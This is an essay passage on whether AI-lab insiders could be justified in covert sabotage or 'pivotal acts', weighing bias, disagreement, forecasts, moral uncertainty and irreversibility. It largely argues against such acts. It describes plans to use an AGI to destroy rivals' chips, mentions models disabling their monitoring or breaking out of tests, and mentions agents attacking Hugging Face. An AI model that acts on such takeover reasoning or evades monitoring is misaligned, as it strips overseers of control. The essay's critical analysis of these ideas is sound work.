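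Christensen thinks the doctor should lose confidence in her diagnosis even though the nurse has told her nothing about the patient. The diagnosis may be correct and every step of her reasoning sound, but a doctor who had reasoned badly would feel just as sure. Checking that the symptoms still support the diagnosis doesn't solve the problem, because she would be using the same tired mind.

Bias weakens the evidence that an insider's conclusion provides. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, then studies its test records and concludes that it is. If she would judge 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones to be dangerous, the chance of danger rises to 50%. But if she wants to find something important, and would therefore judge 60% of safe models to be dangerous, it rises only to about 14%. Now suppose a manager who wants to release the model studies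 the same records and concludes that it is safe. If he would say this of 95% of safe models but also of 70% of dangerous ones, his approval lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 8%. In these two biased cases, an outsider should give the conclusion little weight, and the person who reached it should give it only a little more.

Disagreement is another kind of higher-order evidence. In Christensen's best-known example, five friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and another gets $45. These two have been equally good at this in the past, and neither has had more wine or coffee than the other. Christensen thinks that both should become much less confident in their answers, and that it would be odd for either to conclude from their own answer that the other must have made the mistake.

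Adam Elga defends a general version of this, the *equal weight view*. Before hearing a friend's opinion, a person should estimate how likely the friend is to be right if the two of them disagree. If the person thinks they are equally likely to be right, learning that they do disagree is no reason to change that estimate. Favouring oneself then would mean treating the disagreement as evidence of one's own superior judgment, which Elga considers absurd.

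Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view, which holds that people who are equally able to judge a question should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some event. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while an equally able person misreads it and says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to about 50%. Kelly objects that this ignores the original evidence, which still supports 20%. He thinks what they should believe depends on that evidence as well as on each other's opinions, so the person who read it correctly may stay closer to her original estimate. He accepts that if many able people independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement can outweigh a person's own reading of the evidence.

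Kelly may be right about what the evidence supports, but his view is hard to use, because a person who has misread the evidence also thinks she read it correctly. Pronin's experiments suggest that she will think her opponent is the biased one. A historian of the dispute can say which of them was justified, but a researcher deciding whether to corrupt a training run needs a rule she can apply before anyone knows the answer, and Christensen and Elga give safer advice for that purpose.

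Their advice can still lead to action. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and a colleague she respects puts it at 2%. The simple average is 16%. Averaging the odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the square root, gives about 9%. Either figure gives the colleague reason to worry more than he did, and still gives her ample reason to speak publicly or refuse to work on the model, since neither act requires near certainty.

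### Who counts as equally informed

Elga's rule applies to people one considers equally likely to be right, so a researcher can easily avoid it. If she expects catastrophe, she may also think that sceptics are wrong about how fast AI is improving, how hard it is to control and whether governments can respond, and conclude that they are less likely than she is to be right about the risk. Elga accepts that this can happen in disputes such as the one over abortion, where each side rejects the other's opinions on many connected questions. The reasoning is not always mistaken, but a sceptic can use it equally well to dismiss her judgment.

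When a frightening test result is kept secret, an employee who has seen it knows something that outside experts don't, so she can reasonably give their reassurance less weight. But the colleagues who have also seen it may hold the same shares, read the same essays and eat lunch at the same table, in which case none of them can check her judgment independently.

She can partly address this problem by asking what she knows that outsiders do not, and how much it would change a fair-minded outsider's view of the risk. An unpublished test in which a model disabled its monitoring could change that view a good deal. If she has only heard many worried conversations, the outsider's view might not change at all. An evaluator with inside access, such as the METR staff now working at Anthropic, can sometimes check her answer without making the evidence public.

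In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups, polled in August, largely agreed about what AI could already do, so most of the gap was about how quickly it would improve. Predicting that takes extrapolation as well as inside knowledge. Staff may extrapolate better because they watch each model improve on the last, or worse because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the following month supports the staff's forecast.

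### Rules against one's own cleverness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people should be especially suspicious of reasoning that permits them to break ordinary moral rules. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he describes himself as "running on hostile hardware", meaning a brain that evolved to serve its owner. He suggests that humans may have evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they are morally better than those in power, and then to become corrupt once they gain power. They would not need to plan this, because ancestors who behaved this way would have left more descendants, and their sincerity would have made them more convincing as rebels.

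If that is right, people would think "I should seize control, for everyone's good" whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky applies this to the philosophers' puzzle about killing one innocent person to save five. He accepts that a mind free of such corruption might be right to kill, but says that humans can never *know* the killing is necessary, as the puzzle assumes, because their brains produce that feeling of certainty too easily. So he recommends rules that hold even when one's reasoning says to break them. The Alignment Forum entry *ethical injunction* gives the example of not robbing banks even to give the money to a good cause, and explains that such rules protect people from their own cleverness.

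The experiments on motivated reasoning are enough reason to distrust a conclusion that is both flattering and convenient, even if the evolutionary explanation, which is speculative, turns out to be wrong. Another reason for distrust is that even an unbiased person could not foresee most of the long chain of consequences that would follow from robbing a bank or wrecking a computer system.

Some people have been right to break rules, which is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's argument. Nearly everyone thinks it right, for example, to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. But most people would agree to that exception in advance, before they had any stake in it. The argument is strongest when only the person who wants the exception can see the need for it. It therefore applies more strongly to secret sabotage than to Zhang's release of the coronavirus genome, which broke a government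 order but deceived nobody. It also applies to executives who conclude that they must race to build a dangerous technology because others would handle it worse.

William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI on teams that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, had a similar worry. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he proposes eight principles that could have guided a Manhattan Project scientist who was biased, misinformed or deliberately misled. He wants rules that limit the damage if the person following them is wrong, because there were plausible arguments for joining the project and for dropping the bomb.

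Two of the principles apply to decisions that risk disaster. The first is that decision-makers should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and at least include someone with no conflict of interest. Saunders applies this to safety researchers too, because he thinks people who have worked hard to make something safe also struggle to think critically about how it could go wrong. The second is that decision-makers should have overwhelming evidence that the benefits exceed the risks, and independent reviewers should check their case. He suggests that benefits perhaps ten times the risks could be enough, if people are confident that their estimates are not wrong by a factor of ten.

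The other six are about races. Anyone who builds a dangerous technology in order to beat a rival should:

- write down in advance what would make them stop
- keep finding out how close the rival really is
- compare the harm of the rival's winning with the risks of racing
- seriously try alternatives, such as negotiation
- avoid giving power to people whom nobody can hold to account
- notice when they can no longer keep to these principles, in which case the safest course is usually to leave.

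Saunders says he began thinking about this while OpenAI was drafting its safety policy. Staff discussed whether the company might release a model it had rated a "critical" risk, a category that included systems able to cause millions of deaths. The first draft did not rule this out, and a senior executive asked whether the company might sometimes want to do it. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI added a commitment not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. Saunders credits the company for that, but the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders eventually resigned.

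He includes sabotage among the alternatives to a race, and mentions the wartime attacks on heavy water production in Norway. But he would not condone sabotage of AI projects by anyone today, or by anyone except a government at any time. That fits his first principle, because a lone saboteur has sought no authority.

Saunders's own example shows how hard it is to recognise overwhelming evidence, since evidence often looks more conclusive once people know that nothing went wrong. He wrote that calculations had shown beyond reasonable doubt that the first atomic test would not set fire to the atmosphere. A reader replied that Fermi and others kept checking until the day of the test, which they would hardly have done if they had been satisfied.

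### The record of forecasts

Outsiders can check insiders' judgment by looking at their past predictions, without having to guess their motives. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and false identities. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

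In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, and no wave of fake news followed, so the delay probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse. GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be of much use to a propagandist who could hire cheap writers. OpenAI was wrong about that model, though less wrong about the technology. In 2024 it reported that five covert propaganda campaigns had been using its much better later models but had little success in reaching an audience. Its mistake about GPT-2 did little harm, since OpenAI had announced what it was doing and could release the rest at any time.

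Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June 2019 that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI was still withholding, and would publish it because he thought the fears exaggerated. He decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. They persuaded him mainly that researchers would one day need the habit of holding back, and less that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. When he announced his plan, he had not realised that his copy was much weaker than the original.

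Sceptics have made mistakes too, often by underestimating how fast AI would progress. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score about 13% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems by June 2022, according to Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley researcher who commissioned the forecasts. The actual score was 50%, close to what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

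In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but the gap hardly narrowed.

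Some of the shorter-term questions have since been settled. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. But the institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how much risk they saw. Accuracy about benchmarks may not carry over to catastrophe, so the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction isn't necessarily wrong too.

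The institute ran another survey in April and May 2026, asking its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming this happens before 2100. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, expects a similar milestone far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

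These forecasts cannot both be nearly right. The institute's panel answered before the summer's events, and both its groups have a history of expecting too little. The AI Futures Project has newer evidence, but it changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company, which outsiders can't fully check. Its forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions, having pushed them back in late 2025. A large revision can be a reasonable response to new facts, but an employee who took an irreversible step because of one forecast might find that the next no longer supported it.

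All these track records are for forecasts of what AI will be able to do and when. No one has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened, so a researcher's success in forecasting capabilities is only indirect evidence for their forecast of disaster.

### Checks that a worried insider can use

Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case is the check with the best direct evidence. Babcock and colleagues tested it with 49 pairs of business students in the motorcycle dispute. Of the 26 pairs who negotiated as usual, nine failed to settle. Of the 23 pairs in which both sides first listed the weak points of their own case, only one failed to settle. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of what the judge would award was about $4,700 in these pairs, compared with about $21,800 in the others. Other experimenters have reduced overconfidence and other biases by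 having people argue for the opposite conclusion. Most of these experiments were small, and participants spent an hour on the task, whereas a researcher may spend a career on theirs. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But the exercise takes little effort, and a researcher who can't think of any weakness in the case for drastic action has probably not tried.

People also reason more carefully if they expect to have to justify their views. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, this expectation reduced bias only when people had it before they saw the evidence. Later work by Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner suggests that people who know what their listeners think tend to shift their own views towards it. An employee who opens a worrying set of test records should therefore decide at once to explain them to someone whose opinion she can't predict. Explaining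 them to a like-minded friend after she has made up her mind will help much less.

Most of the evidence for deciding in advance what would change one's mind comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large American trials of heart disease treatments published before 2000 reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published after that, when researchers had to register in advance which result they would count as success, only 2 did. Other things changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it stopped researchers from choosing the best-looking result afterwards. A safety researcher can similarly record, before a test, which outcomes would make her more worried and which would make her less. If she can think of no result that would reassure her, her belief doesn't depend on the test.

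Scoring short-term predictions works for ordinary questions. In large forecasting tournaments, brief training in probability improved accuracy by around 10%, and regular scoring showed who forecast well. A researcher who scored her own predictions would learn whether the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, but the Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest she would learn little about the accuracy of her extinction estimate.

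There is less evidence that review by somebody with opposite incentives changes minds, though it sounds like the best check. In a 2024 project, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spend weeks examining each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' barely moved from 0.1%. The exercise did clarify where they disagreed, and it identified some events before 2030 that would change one group's estimate or the other's.

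Such a review is more useful to an insider when the question is narrow. A product manager who wants to release a model has a strong reason to look for an innocent explanation of an alarming test result, and may find a mistake in how the test was set up. The researcher can ask for this check without revealing what she is thinking of doing. But she cannot show a plan for secret sabotage to the people most likely to find its faults, so the plan will not get a proper review even if the belief behind it does.

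## Proposals for one small group to stop dangerous AI by itself

An engineer who ruined one company's training run would not stop the others. Some people who expect AI to kill everyone have therefore discussed plans for a single group to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. The best-known version came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation he co-founded. MIRI now campaigns for an international treaty instead.

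### The idea of a pivotal act

A *pivotal act* is a single act by a small group that would permanently change the course of AI development, for example by preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. The term originally had a broader meaning. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an action by anyone that will make a large positive difference a billion years later.

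The entry compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. Dealing continues until an ace or some other game-ending card turns up. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. The entry's examples of achievements that would not be pivotal include curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis.

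The definition is strict so that researchers cannot present easy work as vital. Somebody who studies how self-driving trucks cause unemployment might otherwise call the work pivotal by arguing that unemployment makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. But a commenter in *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that the concept nudges people towards heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safer. Flying, for example, became safe through thousands of small changes to design, training and accident reporting, few of which would have looked pivotal.

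In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticizes the argument for using force, which he says dozens of people had made to him. The argument has three steps. First, artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause human extinction unless its developers are extremely careful. Second, if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Third, the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

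Yudkowsky argued that nothing gentler would work. In *AGI Ruin*, which Critch quotes in a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI weak enough to be harmless is also too weak to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He argued that if one company were persuaded to stop, another company would cause the catastrophe instead, or an open-source project would a year later. His example of a strong enough act was destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He chose it partly to be frank about how drastic such an act would have to be.

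Destroying the chips once would not be enough, because factories could make more. The group would have to keep monitoring the whole world and intervening, which is closer to governing than to a single act. People outside the group would not have agreed to this and could not vote it out, so the group would have to answer to them on Estlund's question of what makes it boss.

### Critch's objections and the replies

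Critch thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone could carry it out. A company that meant to shut down its rivals by force would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. These employees would find it hard to work with outsiders, and as the company grew they would start to distrust new colleagues who disagreed with the plan. If they ever controlled a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. The competitors would probably hear of the plan, because employees change jobs and talk. They would then fear for their property and even their lives, and would race harder to get AGI first.

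Critch supports these predictions with reasoning rather than data, though researchers' anger over the hidden limits in Fable 5 fits them. Rivals would presumably react far more strongly to a plan to destroy their computers.

He also thinks the argument is invalid. He accepts the first two steps, except that he would blame "the world" rather than the first group for letting other projects continue. But he thinks the third step doesn't follow, because a group with an AGI need not use it to attack anybody. Well before a company has an AGI, it will probably have built systems that surprise people. It can show these systems to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help bring in regulation.

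Critch does want humanity to be able to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency. He objects to AI developers planning and building the system for doing so, partly because they would be relying on an AGI that might be deceiving them. In his follow-up, he suggests that several states and companies could each build and run part of the system, which he calls a *pivotal process*. This would be slower and need far more coordination, but it would not change the whole world at once, and no single group would have to frighten everyone else.

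One reader replied that supporters of pivotal acts are just more pessimistic about persuading governments, not making a logical mistake. The reader argued that calling something the UN's job does little good if nobody can get the UN to do it. This pessimism has proved partly right. More than four years later, no treaty limits AI development, and the first serious bills in Congress are only days old. But politicians have been easier to alarm than the pessimists expected, and they were alarmed largely by the kind of evidence Critch had in mind, such as models that broke out of tests.

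Another reader questioned the second step. A safe AGI might protect people from unsafe ones by helping to make vaccines, deter attacks and reach agreements, and the other projects could then keep running. Whether this would work depends on how much easier attack is than defence, and nobody knows that for systems that do not exist yet.

Yudkowsky's reply concerned Critch's example of a pivotal process, a worldwide network of devices that would disable any equipment running a rogue AI. He asked who would control it, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. He has a good point that such a network would need plenty of force however many organisations ran it. His objection is weaker on the question of authority, because if ten governments each control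 a part, each can refuse to go along with a mistake and each has to answer to somebody, while a company acting alone has neither check.

### From a secret plan to a treaty

According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a post by MIRI's chief executive, MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. Its first aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, followed by telling the public about the danger, and then technical research. MIRI thought researchers were very unlikely to learn how to control such systems in time. It had also noticed that policymakers were discussing extinction much more, and more sensibly, since the release of ChatGPT.

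The change does not show that Critch had persuaded MIRI. A pivotal act requires a powerful AI that its makers can control, so an organisation that has lost hope of controlling one can't carry out the plan, whatever it thinks of the ethics. Some supporters were unhappy with the change, and one commented that MIRI would probably gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing the technical work that might have solved the problem.

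In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft agreement under which states would halt dangerous AI advances until development can proceed without risks such as extinction (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The team admits that a halt would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, and might give authoritarian governments new openings, but it thinks racing is worse. MIRI (2026) still maintained in May that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

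Yudkowsky now argues that only governments can stop AI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he proposes a treaty to gather the chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, states would enforce the treaty with a conventional airstrike on an illegal data centre. He wrote the essay after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, and much of it argues that private violence is useless. If an attacker ruined one company, he writes, others would buy the chips it had planned to buy. If a researcher died, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. He argues that stopping 5% of AI research would save nobody and would only slightly delay everyone's death.

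*You can't trust violence*, another LessWrong essay, adds that attacks would help critics discredit people who worry about AI and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. They would also encourage governments to treat AI as a national security issue, which would make public oversight and cooperation between countries harder.

These arguments about what works count against sabotage by an employee as well as firebombs. By themselves they do not rule out a pivotal act, which by definition would succeed in stopping everyone. Yudkowsky has another argument that does apply to a pivotal act, which is that a well-functioning state uses force predictably. People know the rules and can avoid punishment by following them, as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. They could not do that if any group with a strong enough conviction were allowed to use force.

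Some readers objected that states also use force capriciously, and that Parliament was defending the law when it fought Charles I. Both points are true, so being a government is not enough to justify using force. But unlike a secret group with a powerful AI, Parliament acted in public and could claim to be upholding rules that both sides already recognised.

### Should anyone let smaller accidents happen?

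In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne consider four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientists may find that extremely powerful AI is too hard to build. Governments may ban it. Powerful AI may have goals that don't lead it to destroy us. Or people may be able to detect and disable any AI whose goals would lead it to destroy us. Humanity survives if any of the four works, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all of them fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 50% × 50% × 50% × 50%, or 6.25%.

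A ban is hard to achieve because people don't agree about the danger, AI is profitable, and no country wants to stop while others continue. Cappelen and his co-authors think an accident might overcome the disagreement and countries' reluctance to stop while others continue. The accident would have to be large enough to alarm people, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to dismiss as something engineers could fix with a small change.

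This implies that safety research may do hidden harm by preventing small accidents. They imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system that could have destroyed a small city. Nobody is hurt, so nobody bans anything, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and kills everyone. They suggest that people who care about AI safety put more effort into *accident leveraging*, which means using an accident or a near miss to win a ban on dangerous research.

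Their own method gives a rough idea of the hidden harm from preventing accidents. Suppose that preventing accidents lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 20%. The chance of destruction then rises from 6.25% to 10%. But if the same work also raises the chance of detecting and disabling dangerous systems from 50% to 70%, the chance of destruction is 6%, slightly lower than at the start. Nobody has good figures for either effect, so the argument shows that accident prevention could backfire but gives little reason to think that it does.

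Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object on ethical grounds that the strategy seems to require making serious harm much more likely in order to win support for a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that it would work, because companies would describe a small accident as a glitch and a very large one might come too late. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until they were strong enough to win, giving no warning.

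In a reply, Cappelen and colleagues deny that they support causing accidents. They want people to be ready to act after one. They accept that putting effort into this preparation instead of prevention could make accidents more likely, but say this is not "allowing" accidents in the sense that matters morally. In their view, people allow harm in that sense mainly when they are ordinarily expected to help and know they could have prevented it.

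This defence works for a campaigner who drafts a bill and waits for the news to make it popular, but not for a safety researcher at an AI company, whose job is to prevent accidents. A researcher who noticed a fault and kept quiet, hoping the damage would push Congress to act, would be like a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown to get a beach closed. The researcher would also be deciding, alone and in secret, which strangers should be harmed. Cappelen and his co-authors blur the distinction between waiting for accidents and allowing them when they suggest that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards to licensing models beforehand, because licensing would prevent more accidents.

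Enough accidents happen despite efforts to prevent them that nobody has to allow one in order to learn from it. OpenAI was trying to contain its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, and the attack still became one of Amodei's reasons for calling for slower development. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that campaigners can hardly use an accident convincingly if they did nothing to prevent it.

Their own alternative has similar problems. They think rapid job losses could unite workers around the world behind a ban, so people worried about AI might support faster automation for a while. Some would speed it up while others organised the backlash. They concede that the plan is ethically dubious, but think it better than leveraging accidents because society generally permits firms to replace workers with machines. They also concede that it might backfire if the public found out, which makes it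 hard to reconcile with the publicity condition. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would work, because the Luddites failed, unrest in one country does little to change policy in another, and an economy that relies more on AI finds it harder to give up. The one encouraging precedent they offer is a New Jersey law, inspired partly by fears of automation, that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

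### Governments that threaten sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should deter one another from a reckless race by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They start from a worry much like Yudkowsky's. A country that builds superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop it before it succeeds, and if it knows that they can, it has little reason to try.

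They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack one another because each could retaliate. They think the great powers are already in this position, and that governments should make it more stable. For instance, governments could say in advance what would provoke a response, keep data centres away from cities, and let one another verify what they are doing.

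Under this proposal, governments would make the decisions and act partly in the open. A threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, whereas an employee who plans to spoil a training run has to hide the plan from everyone it affects. A government also answers to a legislature, courts or at least some colleagues, and it can negotiate before it acts and stop if it gets what it wants. So the proposal doesn't support a researcher who wants to do the same thing privately, even one who agrees with the government about the danger.

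An American president's mandate for such an attack is still weak. The president may have authority from American voters, but not from the Chinese engineers whose workplace the United States attacks, or from people in other countries who would suffer if the attack led to a war. Yudkowsky's treaty would have a stronger mandate, because the states that signed it would have agreed to the rules and the penalty.

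Deterrence is also harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is a distinct event that satellites can usually detect. AI improves gradually, inside buildings, and a government may not know whether a rival is one year from superintelligence or ten. Each government would have to rely on its own estimate, so the unilateralist's curse would apply to states too. If five countries could each sabotage a harmless project, the most fearful one would determine whether it was sabotaged. An unclear threshold could also tempt a government to strike early or race in secret. A country that lost a valuable data centre might not believe that the attacker meant to stop there.

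### When a person is unsure which moral view is right

A researcher might know exactly how dangerous a model is and still not know whether the danger would justify sabotage. *Moral uncertainty* means being unsure which moral view is right, rather than being unsure of the facts. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make decisions under moral uncertainty. They give each view a *credence*, the probability that it is correct.

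Suppose a researcher has 60% credence in a moral view on which the rightness of an act depends on its results, and 40% credence in one on which it is wrong to deceive people or to decide for them without authority. A covert act of sabotage scores +10 on the first view and −30 on the second, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. These scores only illustrate how the methods work and are not estimates for real sabotage.

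The method that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord develop in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. A view's choiceworthiness score measures how strong a reason it gives for or against an act. The researcher multiplies each score by her credence in the view, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Here the total for sabotage is

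0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = 6 − 12 = −6

The total is less than 0, so by this method she should not carry out the sabotage, even though she thinks the view in favour is more likely to be right. If the second score were −15, the total would be 0. If it were above −15, the total would be positive and she should go ahead.

A simpler rule is to follow only the theory in which one has the highest credence. The researcher would then commit the sabotage, however terrible it would be according to the other view. That seems reckless, like serving a guest with a severe allergy a dish that is 60% likely to be safe. What the rule recommends also depends on how she counts theories. If she splits the first view into two versions with 30% credence each, the second view becomes her favourite and the rule forbids the sabotage, though she has not changed her mind about anything.

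Nick Bostrom, working with Ord, suggested a third method, the *moral parliament*. The researcher imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, so the first has 60 seats and the second 40. If the delegates held a single vote by simple majority, the 60 would win. Bostrom instead asks her to imagine that they bargain over many decisions, each believing that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The 40 delegates care a great deal about preventing sabotage, so they might let the majority decide how she spends her money and her career if the majority agrees to rule out sabotage.

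A parliament is more useful when there is an option its members can agree on, so the table adds a third option, a public warning, which both views support.

| Option | View that judges results (60%) | View that forbids deception (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | +10 | −30 | −6 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public warning | +7 | +5 | +6.2 |

Someone who follows only her favoured theory would still choose sabotage, because sabotage scores 10 on that theory and the warning scores 7. Expected choiceworthiness favours the warning, and the majority in the parliament would lose only three points by accepting it. For this researcher, the important comparison is between sabotage and the warning, not between sabotage and doing nothing. People who argue for drastic action often leave out milder options, and moral uncertainty is a good reason to include them.

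### Why the sums can mislead

The calculation assumes that a point on one view's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's, and there may be no fact that makes this true. Scores on a view that judges acts by results can be based on the number of lives at stake, but a view that forbids deception may imply only that sabotage is wrong, without any number attached. Dividing all the scores on the second view by three would still rank the three options in the same order, but sabotage would score −10 on that view, and sabotage's total would be +2 instead of −6.

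One response is to rescale the views so that their scores are equally spread out across the available options. Each view's influence then depends only on its credence. If sabotage and doing nothing were the only options, the view with 60% credence would always win, as it does under the favoured-theory rule. With all three options in the table, the public warning still comes first after rescaling, but sabotage now comes ahead of doing nothing. The warning is therefore the best option with or without rescaling, but the choice between sabotage and doing nothing depends on an assumption about scale that nobody knows how to check.

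Another problem is that a view the researcher considers almost certainly false can determine her decision if it makes the stakes high enough. Suppose she gives 0.1% credence to a view on which sabotage scores +100,000 because so many people might live in future if extinction is prevented. This adds 100 points and raises the total from −6 to about +94. Arbital's talk of differences a billion years from now encourages this reasoning, since almost any act looks obligatory if it might slightly improve so vast a future.

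The same reasoning can just as easily rule out the act. Sabotage might provoke a war or put a more reckless company in the lead, and a 0.1% credence in a view that therefore scored it at −1,000,000 would subtract 1,000 points. The answer then depends on which remote possibilities the researcher thought of and on guesses about their size. Some philosophers would cap how much any one view can count, or ignore very small probabilities. Both remedies need a cut-off that is hard to justify, but without one a worried person can use the method to reach whatever answer she already wanted. If she notices that her whole case rests on a tiny credence multiplied by a huge score, she has good reason to distrust her own judgment.

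### Does irreversibility favour waiting?

People should usually want more evidence before doing something they can't undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this precise in the 1970s by considering whether to build on a piece of wild land. The owner can build later but can't restore the wilderness after building, so waiting has extra value if the owner may learn something in the meantime. Economists call this option value.

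Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and that stopping it secretly and permanently would be worth +30 if it is dangerous and −10 if it is safe. Stopping it now is worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 10 = +2, which is better than never stopping it. But if a test next month will show for certain whether the model is dangerous, someone who waits for the result will stop the model only if it is dangerous. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 30 = +9, which is much better than stopping it now.

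Waiting is also irreversible if the chance to act may disappear. In this example, acting now is better only if the chance that next month will be too late is more than 78%. But if the danger is ten times as bad, so that stopping it would be worth +300, the threshold falls to about 8%. This is why people who expect extinction want to act quickly, and it is not irrational of them. A developer cannot recall a model after letting the public download it, and no one would survive an extinction to learn from it.

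The threshold falls only because the calculation keeps the harm from a false alarm the same. For a pivotal act, that harm would be enormous, since the group would have taken control of a technology from everyone on Earth, perhaps permanently and perhaps after starting a war. If a false alarm is also ten times as bad, the threshold goes back to 78%. The calculation also assumes that the test will settle the matter. If no better evidence is coming, waiting for it gains nothing, though colleagues might still find a mistake in the existing evidence.

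A researcher who holds off on drastic action can still refuse to work on the model, warn a regulator or ask the company to postpone training, as Anthropic did with its next model. Postponing training keeps nearly every option open, including going ahead later. But if it delays a cure for a disease by a year, people the cure could have saved will die while researchers wait for better evidence.
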